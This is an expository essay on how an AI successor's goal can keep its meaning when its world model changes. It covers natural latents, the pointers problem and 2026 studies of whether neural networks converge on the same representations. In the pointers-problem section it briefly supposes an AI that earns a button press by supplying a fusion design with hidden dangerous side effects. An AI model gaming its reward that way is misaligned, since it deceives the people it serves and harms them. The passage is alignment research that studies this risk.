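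His account is less helpful for edge cases. "Six protons" and "six protons and a stable nucleus" are both short descriptions of real similarities, so naturalness does not decide whether carbon-14 counts. It only narrows the candidates to those a chemist might seriously propose.

Measuring naturalness is also hard. Lewis suggested that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. A definition of "person" in terms of quarks and fields would be immensely long, and some gerrymandered physical property could plausibly have a shorter one and fit nearly as well. A more recent formal account, natural latents, replaces definition length with a test of whether a variable makes parts of the world independent of one another.

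How natural a concept is may also depend on what it is used for. *Reward splintering for AI design* contrasts nationality with eye colour. Nationality is much less well defined, but it is important for understanding history, while eye colour matters more in genetics. A historian would have no reason to stop using nationality just because an AI trained mainly for genetics treated it as an unnatural category. People also value some things, such as a family home, for reasons that have little to do with their similarity to anything else.

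### Three tests of "the same goal"

"The successor has the same goal" can therefore mean several things. It could mean that the two goals agree on every case the old ontology could describe, or that they also agree on new cases. It could also mean that the successor's goal is one of several extensions of the old goal that people would accept, even if those extensions disagree on some cases.

Four successors to the diamond maximizer show how these tests can give different results. The old goal valued diamonds at 1 and graphite and silicon crystals at 0, and didn't assign a separate value to carbon-14 diamonds. Suppose the developers would accept any value from 0 to 1 for carbon-14 diamonds, as long as the successor keeps the old values for everything else.

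| Object | Old goal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12 diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graphite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silicon crystal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carbon-14 diamond | None | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

A and B agree on all the old cases and are both acceptable, but they decide the new case differently, so they pass the first and third tests and fail the second. The difference can be large, since A would make the 200 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond and B would make the 80 tonnes of ordinary diamond. A and C also agree on all the old cases, but C is not acceptable because it would turn as much carbon as it could into carbon-14. Comparing them only on old cases would not reveal this. A and D agree about carbon-14 but disagree about silicon. Two copies of C agree on all cases, old and new, but neither is acceptable.

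The tests also have different requirements. For the first, developers need a record of the old goal's values and an ontology map. The second can compare two successors, but it can't compare a successor with its predecessor on cases the predecessor cannot describe, because the predecessor has no verdict on them. Developers could instead compare how the two systems would reach a verdict. If both would defer to chemists, for example, they will still agree after the next discovery, whereas two systems that happen to give carbon-14 the same value may not. For the third, someone has to draw the boundary of the acceptable set, which is the choice of value shown by the chimpanzee example. A wide boundary includes successors as different as A and B, while a narrow one requires people to settle cases they may not have thought about.

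A translation can also be acceptable without matching every old verdict. On AXRP, Armstrong gives the claim that "all men are created equal" as one of his favourite examples of a successful extrapolation, because it leads fairly directly to votes for women. The men who signed the American Declaration of Independence knew that women existed and did not mean to give them the vote. The extension therefore fails the first test on a case the signers could easily describe, yet most people today would put it in the acceptable set. Developers who require agreement with all old cases would rule out such corrections, but if they drop the requirement, they need another reason to reject D.

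## Could natural abstractions serve as a common vocabulary?

Developers would not need an ontology map if the predecessor and the successor already shared the concepts that the goal refers to. Two heating controllers might differ in how they model draughts, walls and skin temperature. But if both kept track of whether anyone was in a room, we could directly compare the values they give to "occupied and warm" and "occupied and cold". The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to hope for shared concepts. It is the claim that many kinds of mind, learning about the same world, arrive at largely the same high-level concepts.

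John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, began to develop the natural abstraction hypothesis around 2020. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, describes an abstraction as a summary with relatively few dimensions that captures the information relevant for prediction. Under the hypothesis, some abstractions are natural in the sense that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. Wentworth separates three claims: that the world allows such summaries, that people's everyday concepts are among them, and that very different systems learn them. Some of these claims could be true without the others. If AI systems converged on concepts that people lack, developers could compare a successor's goal with its predecessor's and still not understand either.

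### Why minds might converge

A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise soon drowns out any effect the hairs have on the mouse. A dog chasing the same cat has a different goal, but it can ignore the hairs too.

Wentworth's telephone theorem makes part of this precise. Take a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before it, such as the states of a sealed gas at successive times. Each variable's information about the start of the chain can only shrink or stay the same along the chain. It cannot fall below zero, so it levels off, and the theorem shows that whatever information survives in the limit passes along the chain almost without error. In the gas, chaotic motion soon wipes out the details of where each molecule was, while the total energy stays the same. Any system predicting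 the gas much later gains nothing from tracking the molecules.

A different argument comes from how children learn words. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that they rule out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. A one-megabyte picture consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures. If "dog" could mean any division of these pictures into dogs and non-dogs, a learner would need roughly that many labelled examples to learn the word. Since a few are enough, the learner must already have a short list of candidate meanings, and the speaker must have much the same list. This is good evidence of convergence among people, but much weaker evidence about machines, because people have similar brains and grow up in similar surroundings.

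### The pointers problem

Shared concepts matter for goals because people rarely want things they could describe in terms of raw physics. People valued trees and one another long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth starts from a standard model of a rational agent, which has a probabilistic model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Most variables in its world model are latent, which means the agent infers them to explain its observations but does not observe them. For example, a person's eyes receive light, and the person infers trees, cars and other people. The person also cares about these inferred things.

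Yet people want the things themselves to go well, not just to look that way. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is happening in a distant country, but none of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and she ranks it low. The system may learn that she prefers unreported genocides to reported ones. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but she can't foresee all their effects, and her model of the world may not include some actions, just as a premodern thinker's would not have included genetic engineering.

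Watching what she does would not reveal everything she cares about either. She may care about the happiness of strangers whom her choices will never affect, and her choices would then give no evidence of how much she cares about them.

The pointers problem is to work out what it means for latent variables in one agent's model to correspond to functions of variables in the environment or in another agent's world model, and which functions those are. Some latent variables correspond to nothing. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, an AI that adopts her model will predict badly, and an AI that keeps its own model will have nothing for her goal to refer to. This is another ontological crisis, but between a person's model and an AI's rather than between one agent's old and new models. Many concepts do refer to something real, though. Trees form a pattern that recurs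 all over the Earth, and examining one tree yields information about others. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a radically different world model could recognise the pattern.

An advanced AI may well understand what people mean by their words, which some critics think will solve the problem, but the AI's goal also has to refer to what it understands. Suppose someone trains a system to get a button pressed, and promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The system may know exactly what she wants and still supply a design with dangerous side effects that she will notice only after pressing the button.

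Other critics doubt that matching concepts is enough. A person might justify nearly everything she does by the wish to please her ancestors, then learn that they no longer exist. She might drop those values, keep them for other reasons, or continue to honour her ancestors in a more abstract sense. Matching the concepts in her model of the world to those in a better one doesn't determine which of these an AI acting for her should assume.

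### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell develop the intuition about trees into a mathematical theory. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have probabilistic models of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities to two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or the same region at two times. Their latent variables may be completely different, the situation that worried Quine. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

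The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the two observables are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Someone who knows Λ then learns nothing about one observable by looking at the other. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two sets of 500 rolls of the same loaded die. Many sixes in the first set make many sixes in the second more likely, but only because they are evidence of how the die is loaded. Someone who knew the exact bias would learn nothing about the second set from the first, so the bias mediates between them.

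The other condition, redundancy, requires that each observable alone determine the latent variable, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In a photograph of a bicycle, any one of many small patches of the frame reveals the colour. In real cases, an observable rarely determines the latent variable exactly, so the theory measures the error by entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known fact has an entropy of 0. A latent variable is approximately redundant if its entropy given each observable alone is at most a small number ε.

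A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any chunk with enough molecules gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so the detailed states of chunks that are far apart are nearly independent given the temperature. Temperature therefore also mediates between them.

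An artificial example shows how the conditions differ. Two artists make drawings that contain the same random green lines, and each artist then adds random purple lines of their own.

| Summary | Does it make the drawings independent? | Does either drawing alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The green lines in the left half | No | Yes |
| All the green lines | Yes | Yes |
| The whole of the first drawing | Yes | No |

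The green lines are a natural latent because they contain everything that the drawings share and nothing else.

### The two theorems

The main theorem is that a latent variable that mediates between the observables determines every redundant one. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable, meaning that either observable alone gives its value. We can then calculate Λ′ twice, once from X₁ and once from X₂. The observables are independent given Λ, so the two results are too. But the results are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. So for each value of Λ, Λ′ has only one possible value.

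Small errors in the conditions cause only a small error in the conclusion. Let ε_med be the number of bits that the observables still share given Λ, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given either observable alone. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is then at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, in the sense that it determines every other one. In the drawings, the whole first drawing determines the green lines, which determine the green lines on the left. It also follows that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other.

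The second theorem answers the question about Alice and Bob. When each agent's latent variable mediates between the observables, Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may use X₁ as his latent variable. X₁ mediates because someone who already knows it can't learn more about it from X₂. So Alice's variable has to be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so hers has to be a function of X₂ alone too, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

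The theorem would fail without the assumption that Alice's variable mediates. A constant variable is a function of anything Bob might use, but it explains nothing.

### A thousand coin flips, twice

Wentworth and Lorell use an example to show how large the errors are. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0.

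The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant, because the second batch sometimes has a different median. Summing over all possible pairs of results gives an uncertainty of 0.058 bits. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of a half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit, so a rough estimate of the average is also about 0.06 bits.

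The theorem therefore guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The bound tightens to 0.058 bits here because the first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts.

The example illustrates the first theorem, but the median is not itself a natural latent, because knowing it does not make the batches independent. Under the same assumptions, the batches share about 3.9 bits of information, most of which the median leaves out. We can include more by summarising the first batch in finer detail, but the second batch then reveals less of the summary:

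| Summary of the first batch | Uncertainty about it given the second batch | Information the batches still share given the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 the share of heads falls in | 0.4 bits | 1.0 bit |
| The exact number of heads | 6.1 bits | 0 bits |

None of these summaries comes close to meeting both conditions. With larger batches, the shared information grows while the smallest achievable errors stay about the same, so the errors become smaller relative to the shared information. A looser version of redundancy allows noise in the latent variable. This suits a quantity like the exact bias better but gives a weaker guarantee of translation. In 2025, a proof was announced that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a strict one of similar quality also exists, but the proof had a fatal flaw.

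### What the theorems offer a goal

Developers need only the first theorem to translate a goal. It requires the old concept to be redundant and the successor's latent variable to mediate between the observables. The old concept doesn't have to capture everything the observables share.

The first theorem helps with de Blanc's agent, whose goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature lost its meaning when its model no longer contained classical atoms. Suppose the classical and quantum models make the same predictions about two halves of a warm room. Either half is enough to determine the temperature, so whatever the quantum model uses to explain why the halves resemble each other must also determine it, even if that model contains no classical atoms. The agent would still have to find the function that gives the temperature, but it would know that one existed.

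The heating controller is a harder case. Suppose the successor has no variable for people, but it models the sounds in the house and the use of electricity, and has a latent variable that fully explains the correlation between them. If each signal alone revealed whether anyone was at home, that latent variable would have to determine it too. But the signals can mislead, because people sleep and leave the radio on when they go out. If the house is occupied half the time and each signal is wrong 1% of the time, the uncertainty about occupancy given one signal is 0.08 bits, and the theorem limits the uncertainty given the successor's variable to 0.16 bits. If each signal is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is 0.94 bits, which is barely below the 1 bit of uncertainty without any evidence.

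### Applying the theorems to a successor

Alice and Bob have to agree on the probabilities of the observables. Developers usually build a successor to get better predictions, so it will often disagree with its predecessor. The theorems tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but in general they do not tolerate small disagreements about the observables. A variant of the theory that measures information by the length of computer programs may handle these disagreements better. Developers can also leave out the observables on which the two systems disagree, since X₁ and X₂ need not cover everything that either system predicts. They might then have a guarantee for "warm", where the old model was already good, but none for the subtler matters on which the successor improves.

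There may also be no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of the first observable always equals some function of the second, and the observables are independent given that shared value. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent, even approximately. Each flip is a single bit, so a variable that the first flip determines is either constant or equivalent to that flip. A constant would not make the flips independent, and the first flip cannot be determined from the others.

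Whether a concept counts as a natural abstraction can therefore depend on how we divide the world into observables. A single atom is not enough to tell a dog from a cat, but a piece of tissue that contains DNA is, so "dog" may be redundant across large pieces of the animal but not across atoms. Larger pieces do not always help. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, the position of one arm may be consistent with two different activities, and only the arrangement of all the parts shows which is under way. Numbers raise a similar problem, since no single object among a rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor shows that there are three.

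When a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees that it can be calculated from the successor's latent variable. This may be a weak guarantee. In one step of the proof, Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable, and this case includes a successor that simply stores raw video. Anyone with a good enough procedure could calculate from the video whether a room was occupied, but the successor would not have the concept in any useful sense. The theorem also sets no limit on how hard the calculation is. If only one key would turn an encrypted message into readable text, the message alone determines the original text, but nobody may be able to recover it in practice.

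The guarantee also allows disagreement over rare cases, which can be the ones that matter. In living things, about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14. Suppose one system's concept of carbon includes carbon-14 and another's excludes it. If we know how one system classifies an atom, our remaining uncertainty (entropy) about how the other classifies it is about 0.00000000004 bits, so any practical test of approximate agreement would treat the two concepts as the same. But the difference can determine which kind of diamond a diamond maximizer makes. Entropy is an average over the world as it is, and an agent pursuing a goal can make rare cases common.

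Finally, a system can have a concept without its goal depending on it. The waterworks' second successor can identify exactly which water its predecessor would have classified as unsafe, but it still assigns a value of 0.9 to water that is high only in lead.

### Criticism of the theory

*Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field, which includes natural latents, has the equivalent of one to ten people working full time. The entry lists Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) as another formal approach besides Wentworth and Lorell's.

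One complaint is that the theory has too few worked examples. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the choice of representative concepts and how loosely existing accounts connect the mathematics to them. The coin example partly supports this complaint, since it is precise but concerns the median of a batch of flips. The treatment of gases and dice is informal and gives no error bounds to compare with the accuracy a real goal requires.

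Reviewers who examined Wentworth's programme in detail in 2023 objected, among other things, that its early theorems held only in infinite limits, while real systems are finite, and did not cover how a mind encodes a concept. Wentworth largely accepted both points, and the 2025 theorems do apply to finite systems, with measurable errors. They still do not describe that encoding, so a developer who inspects a successor's internals has no guide to where the concept is.

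The reviewers also objected that the results depend on the choice of variables. A physicist can describe a cloud of particles by the position of each one, or by the centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it. Information that is redundant in one description may not be in the other. Wentworth answered that physical influence travels from place to place, which favours variables that each describe a small region. This reply works well for a wooden chair, whose parts all reveal its position, but is less convincing for a company or a currency, whose parts need not be near one another.

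They also asked whether natural concepts are distinct or shade into a continuum. The angular speed and the temperature of a spinning gear are both redundant across its parts, but so is any mixture of the two, such as the speed multiplied by the temperature. The theorem about two natural latents does not determine which of these a mind should treat as basic, because variables that determine each other count as equivalent. In an ideal gas, for example, temperature and pressure together carry the same information as temperature and density. This need not hinder a comparison of goals. If one controller has a goal about pressure and another has a goal about density and temperature, the gas law converts each goal into the other's terms.

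### Does convergence come from the world or from the data?

Even if AI systems do converge on the concepts people use, this might be because people supplied their data. Vision models learn from photographs of things people chose to photograph, taken with cameras that record the wavelengths human eyes can see, and language models learn from what people wrote. On this view, two models both learn "car" because people photograph and discuss cars in similar ways. A model trained on simulations of protein folding or on the large-scale structure of the universe might instead develop concepts that match nothing in human language.

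Adding every available dataset might not remove the difficulty. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the transition between them is often not smooth. For example, general relativity describes distances in space and time with a single structure, which splits into two in the limit that gives Newton's theory. If even physicists use a patchwork of theories, a system that learned from all the data might also end up with a patchwork of concepts, each useful at its own scale.

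Defenders of the hypothesis reply that natural abstractions are grounded in facts about the world. The energy, volume and number of particles of a sealed gas summarise everything that any observer, human or machine, could use to predict its state much later, because the motion of the molecules destroys all other useful information. Critics answer that this example also depends on choices, since the standard definition of a gas's entropy requires dividing the possible states of its molecules into cells whose size physics does not fix. They add that temperature has no single definition in terms of small parts, since a gas consists of molecules and radiation of photons.

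The second criticism is weaker than it looks, because a natural latent need not be defined the same way in terms of each system's parts. For example, when the air in a hot oven and the radiation between its walls are at equilibrium, either one alone is enough to determine the temperature, and their detailed states are independent given the temperature. Temperature is therefore a natural latent across the two, even though they are made of different parts.

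The argument from data is stronger, but the theory can accommodate most of it. Natural latents always depend on the choice of observables, so systems that observe different things may have different natural latents without contradicting any theorem. The broader hypothesis, that a wide variety of minds will share the concepts people care about, is still disputed. Measured similarity between trained networks is relevant to this hypothesis, but most of those networks learned from much the same data.

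Which side is right may not matter for comparing a predecessor with its successor. If both learned from human writing and photographs, they may share enough concepts for that reason alone. It matters more when developers change the training. A successor that learns mainly from simulations, or from data that other AI systems produced, might lose concepts that came from human culture and keep those that come from physics. Temperature would be fairly likely to survive such a change, perhaps more so than "occupied".

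### Fairness and consent

Goals for powerful AI systems are likely to involve concepts such as fairness and consent, which people made and continue to change. These concepts could still be natural abstractions. People also make laws, but the police, the courts and the public in a country mostly agree on what its laws are, so an observer could learn the main rules from any of these groups. An alien would need some representation of these laws to model the society well. It could not make theft legal by adopting different concepts, because the law would change only if many people behaved differently.

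By the same reasoning, a society's general rules about consent could be natural abstractions. Its courts, hospitals and everyday conversations all carry information about when a signature counts as agreement and when threats invalidate it. A successor that predicted these institutions well would probably have to capture the rules.

The redundancy condition may not hold for whether a particular person consented. A patient may sign a form and nod because she agrees or because she is afraid of her doctor, and if the form and the nod look the same in both cases, neither shows whether she consented. Wentworth makes a similar point about happiness, which people value even though a smiling face may be a grimace. The theorem covers concepts that each of several observations would reveal, but people often care about states of mind that no available observation reveals. Two systems could therefore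 make identical predictions about every form and every nod but disagree about who had consented.

Fairness also has clear cases and contested ones. Suppose two people earn £90 together, and one worked twice as long as the other. Nearly everyone would call it unfair if one person took all the money for no reason, so one person's verdict is good evidence of another's. But some would divide the money equally, £45 each, and others would divide it by hours worked, £60 and £30. If people are evenly split, one person's view is little evidence of the next person's. The way opinion divides is the information that is redundant across large groups of people. A successor might learn that pattern accurately, but a fact about people's opinions doesn't determine how to share the £90. If the predecessor had been following one of the two rules, its developers would have to specify which one the successor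 should follow.

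## Do trained neural networks converge on the same concepts?

Researchers can partly test whether different minds arrive at the same concepts by training many neural networks and comparing what they learned. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, which is the layer's representation of that input. If separately trained networks represent inputs in similar ways, a successor is more likely to have the concepts that its predecessor's goal refers to. But the lists can't be compared number by number. One network may produce 1,000 numbers per layer and another 4,000, and even in two networks of the same size, the seventh number in one doesn't correspond to the seventh in the other.

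### Comparing networks of different sizes

Researchers compare two networks by comparing how similarly each one represents different inputs. They give both networks the same inputs and record, for each network, the similarity between its representations of every pair of inputs. This produces a table for each network with one row and one column per input, so the tables have the same shape even if the networks differ in size.

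Suppose the old and new heating controllers are neural networks, and we give both the same four pictures. The old one produces two numbers for each picture and the new one produces three.

| Picture | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the armchair | (2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Person at the window | (2, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Dog in the armchair | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Dog at the window | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |

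In both networks, the first number is positive for people and negative for dogs, and the other numbers depend on where the warm shape is. The old network separates people from dogs more strongly, and the new one separates the armchair from the window more strongly.

To measure the similarity of two pictures, we multiply their activations position by position and add the results. In the old network, the two pictures of a person have a similarity of 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. (We would first subtract the average activations over all pictures, but here the averages are zero.)

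| Similarity of "person in the armchair" to | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 5 | 3 |
| Person at the window | 3 | −1 |
| Dog in the armchair | −3 | 1 |
| Dog at the window | −5 | −3 |

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how well two such tables match. If K and L are the full tables, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

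where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. Every row of our tables contains the same four numbers in a different order, so one row is enough. The top of the fraction is 15 − 3 − 3 + 15 = 24, the bottom is √(68 × 20) = 36.9, and CKA is 0.65. The scale runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a network's representations together, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change the score.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is a simpler measure. For each input, we find the k inputs with the closest representations in each network and count what fraction of them the two networks share, then average over all inputs. With k = 1, the nearest neighbour of "person in the armchair" is "person at the window" in the old network and "dog in the armchair" in the new one. The other three pictures also have different neighbours in the two networks, so the overlap is 0. Two unrelated networks would share k/(n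 − 1) of their neighbours on average, where n is the number of inputs. In this example, that is a third. The controllers therefore look moderately similar by one measure and entirely different by the other, although a person is equally easy to tell from a dog in both.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations become more similar, even if one network learned from images and another from text. In their view, images and text reflect the same world, so networks that learn from either converge on a shared statistical model of it. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what people perceive is a shadow of a deeper reality.

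Their main evidence came from photographs with captions. A vision model processes each photograph, a language model processes its caption, and comparing the two models' similarity tables shows how far they represent the same items as alike. The better the language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models, on both global measures such as CKA and local ones such as neighbour overlap. This would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the two kinds of model receive quite different data. Three studies in 2026 tested how much of this match remains under closer examination.

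### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of activations in a layer. Their calculations imply that if two networks produce d unrelated random numbers for each of n inputs, the networks' CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 activations, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. This happens because random representations in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Each network's table of similarities between inputs therefore has large numbers where an input is compared with itself and small ones everywhere else, so the two tables match.

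Width also inflates CKA when two networks are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of inputs, the measured CKA of two partly similar random representations approaches 1 as they become wider, whatever the true value. Width hardly inflates neighbour overlap, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 1%.

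The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually calculate the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 scores, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

Their correction measures chance similarity directly. They shuffle the captions so that each photograph goes with the wrong one, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. After 500 shuffles, they take the score that only 5% of the results exceed as the threshold. A real score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a higher one becomes

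(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1.

They applied the correction to Huh and colleagues' test, using 1,024 photographs and captions from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity scores correlated with the capability of the language model:

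| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in adjustment for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction removed most of the trend in CKA and almost none of the trend in neighbour overlap. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both measures. The results are therefore still evidence that vision and language models have something in common, but they are weaker evidence that the models come to share more of their overall structure as they improve.

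Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near which others, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks whose whole structure matched would also share neighbours. They also tried a variant of CKA that counts only very close inputs and depends on exactly how close they are. After correction, it showed no more agreement than chance for most pairs of models, so the models' agreement about which inputs are neighbours does not extend to the distances between them.

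### Trees and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison cannot show which of these differences matters. It therefore introduces a measure that covers all the inputs at once but ignores distances.

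For each network, the method finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the tree always has 1,023 links. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. If the inputs form two distant clusters, each input's nearest neighbours may all lie in its own cluster, but the tree must contain a link between the clusters.

You et al. used the same photographs and captions, the same number of model pairs and the same correction for chance. All 204 pairs shared more of their trees than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with the models' capability. Across the pairs, tree overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. You et al. conclude that convergence extends from local neighbourhoods to the global scale.

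This is true in a limited sense. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two inputs. So at least 512 of the 1,023 links in every tree connect nearest neighbours, and the tree score was bound to resemble neighbour overlap to some extent. You et al. acknowledge that single links may be short and that other kinds of global structure may behave differently.

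Their results on distance are more informative. They kept the shared neighbours and shared links but counted each one for less if the two networks disagreed about its length. If the lengths are D and D′, each relative to the distances typical of its own network, the link counts for

exp(−|ln(D/D′)|/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table gives the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10%, and the share of the original overlap that remained on average.

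| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the test becomes stricter, so the fall alone shows little. The middle row is about what we would expect if the lengths typically differed by 10%. That is not a large disagreement, though distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway. More importantly, the stricter the test, the less the scores rose with the models' capability, on both the local and the global measure. The two measures differed mainly under extremely strict tests. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still agreed more than chance on their neighbours' distances, but only 40.2% did so on their trees. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of a video or image model with a language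 model, and when You and colleagues measured distances in a way that allows the space of representations to be curved.

### Before and after the decision

Two systems might represent a room in the same way but use that representation differently, and how they use it matters at least as much for comparing their goals. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 questions, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and recorded the activations at the end of each question. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

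They used probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict at each layer whether a model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer where the probe did better than chance as the decision point, where the model settles on an answer. CKA between models averaged 0.875 in the layers before it and 0.274 in the layers after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that language models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently. It is unclear how the 0.274 average fits with another of their results, a CKA of 0.917 in the deep layers.

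The models' representations were also more similar on hard questions than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten answered correctly. Neighbour overlap was likewise higher on the hard questions, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that only a few methods lead to a correct answer in arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they did not test this explanation independently. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on questions they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered identically (0.906).

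They also checked whether shared information affects what models do. A probe trained on one model correctly predicted whether another model would answer a question correctly 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe had found little. Removing the information it relied on from a model's activations changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a repeat with more questions. This is weak evidence, and it concerns only correctness, but the same distinction between having information and acting on it arose at the waterworks, where a successor could identify unsafe water and still give some of it a high value.

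Most surprisingly, Usama and Chang found that models with random parameters were more similar to one another than their trained versions were. Average CKA was 0.864 without training and 0.612 with it, and neighbour overlap was 0.592 and 0.435. They infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture (the way the layers are built and connected) and that training makes models less similar.

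### Where the results conflict

Gröger et al. and You et al. both found that more capable models agree more about which inputs belong together, and that this trend fades when distances have to match. They disagree mainly about whether agreement on which inputs are linked counts as global. Because trees and nearest neighbours overlap, that disagreement is partly about terminology.

The conflict with Usama and Chang is more serious. Under the Platonic hypothesis, networks become more alike as they learn to model the world, but according to Usama and Chang, they start out alike and learning makes them differ.

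Chance similarity explains some of this. Usama and Chang used CKA without the shuffling correction. Their groups of hard and easy questions contained 201 and 224 items, while language models of this size have well over 1,000 activations per layer. Unrelated random representations of that shape would have a CKA above 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so chance inflates their scores less, but the raw scores don't show how much less. Another test by Gröger and colleagues bears directly on the untrained models. They passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, and CKA rose with width even though the networks had no systematic similarity. The shuffling correction brought it back to zero.

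Chance cannot explain the neighbour overlap, though, because the untrained models reached 59% and the chance level with 800 questions is about 1%. The likely reason is that a random network still gives similar activations to similar texts, so similarly worded questions stay close together in every network. Shuffling would not correct for this, because it destroys agreement that comes from the inputs as well as agreement that comes from learning. A score above chance between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they learned the same concepts. Comparing photographs with captions is safer, because the pixels of dog photographs have little in common with the words of their captions, so the networks are unlikely to agree until they have learned something about dogs.

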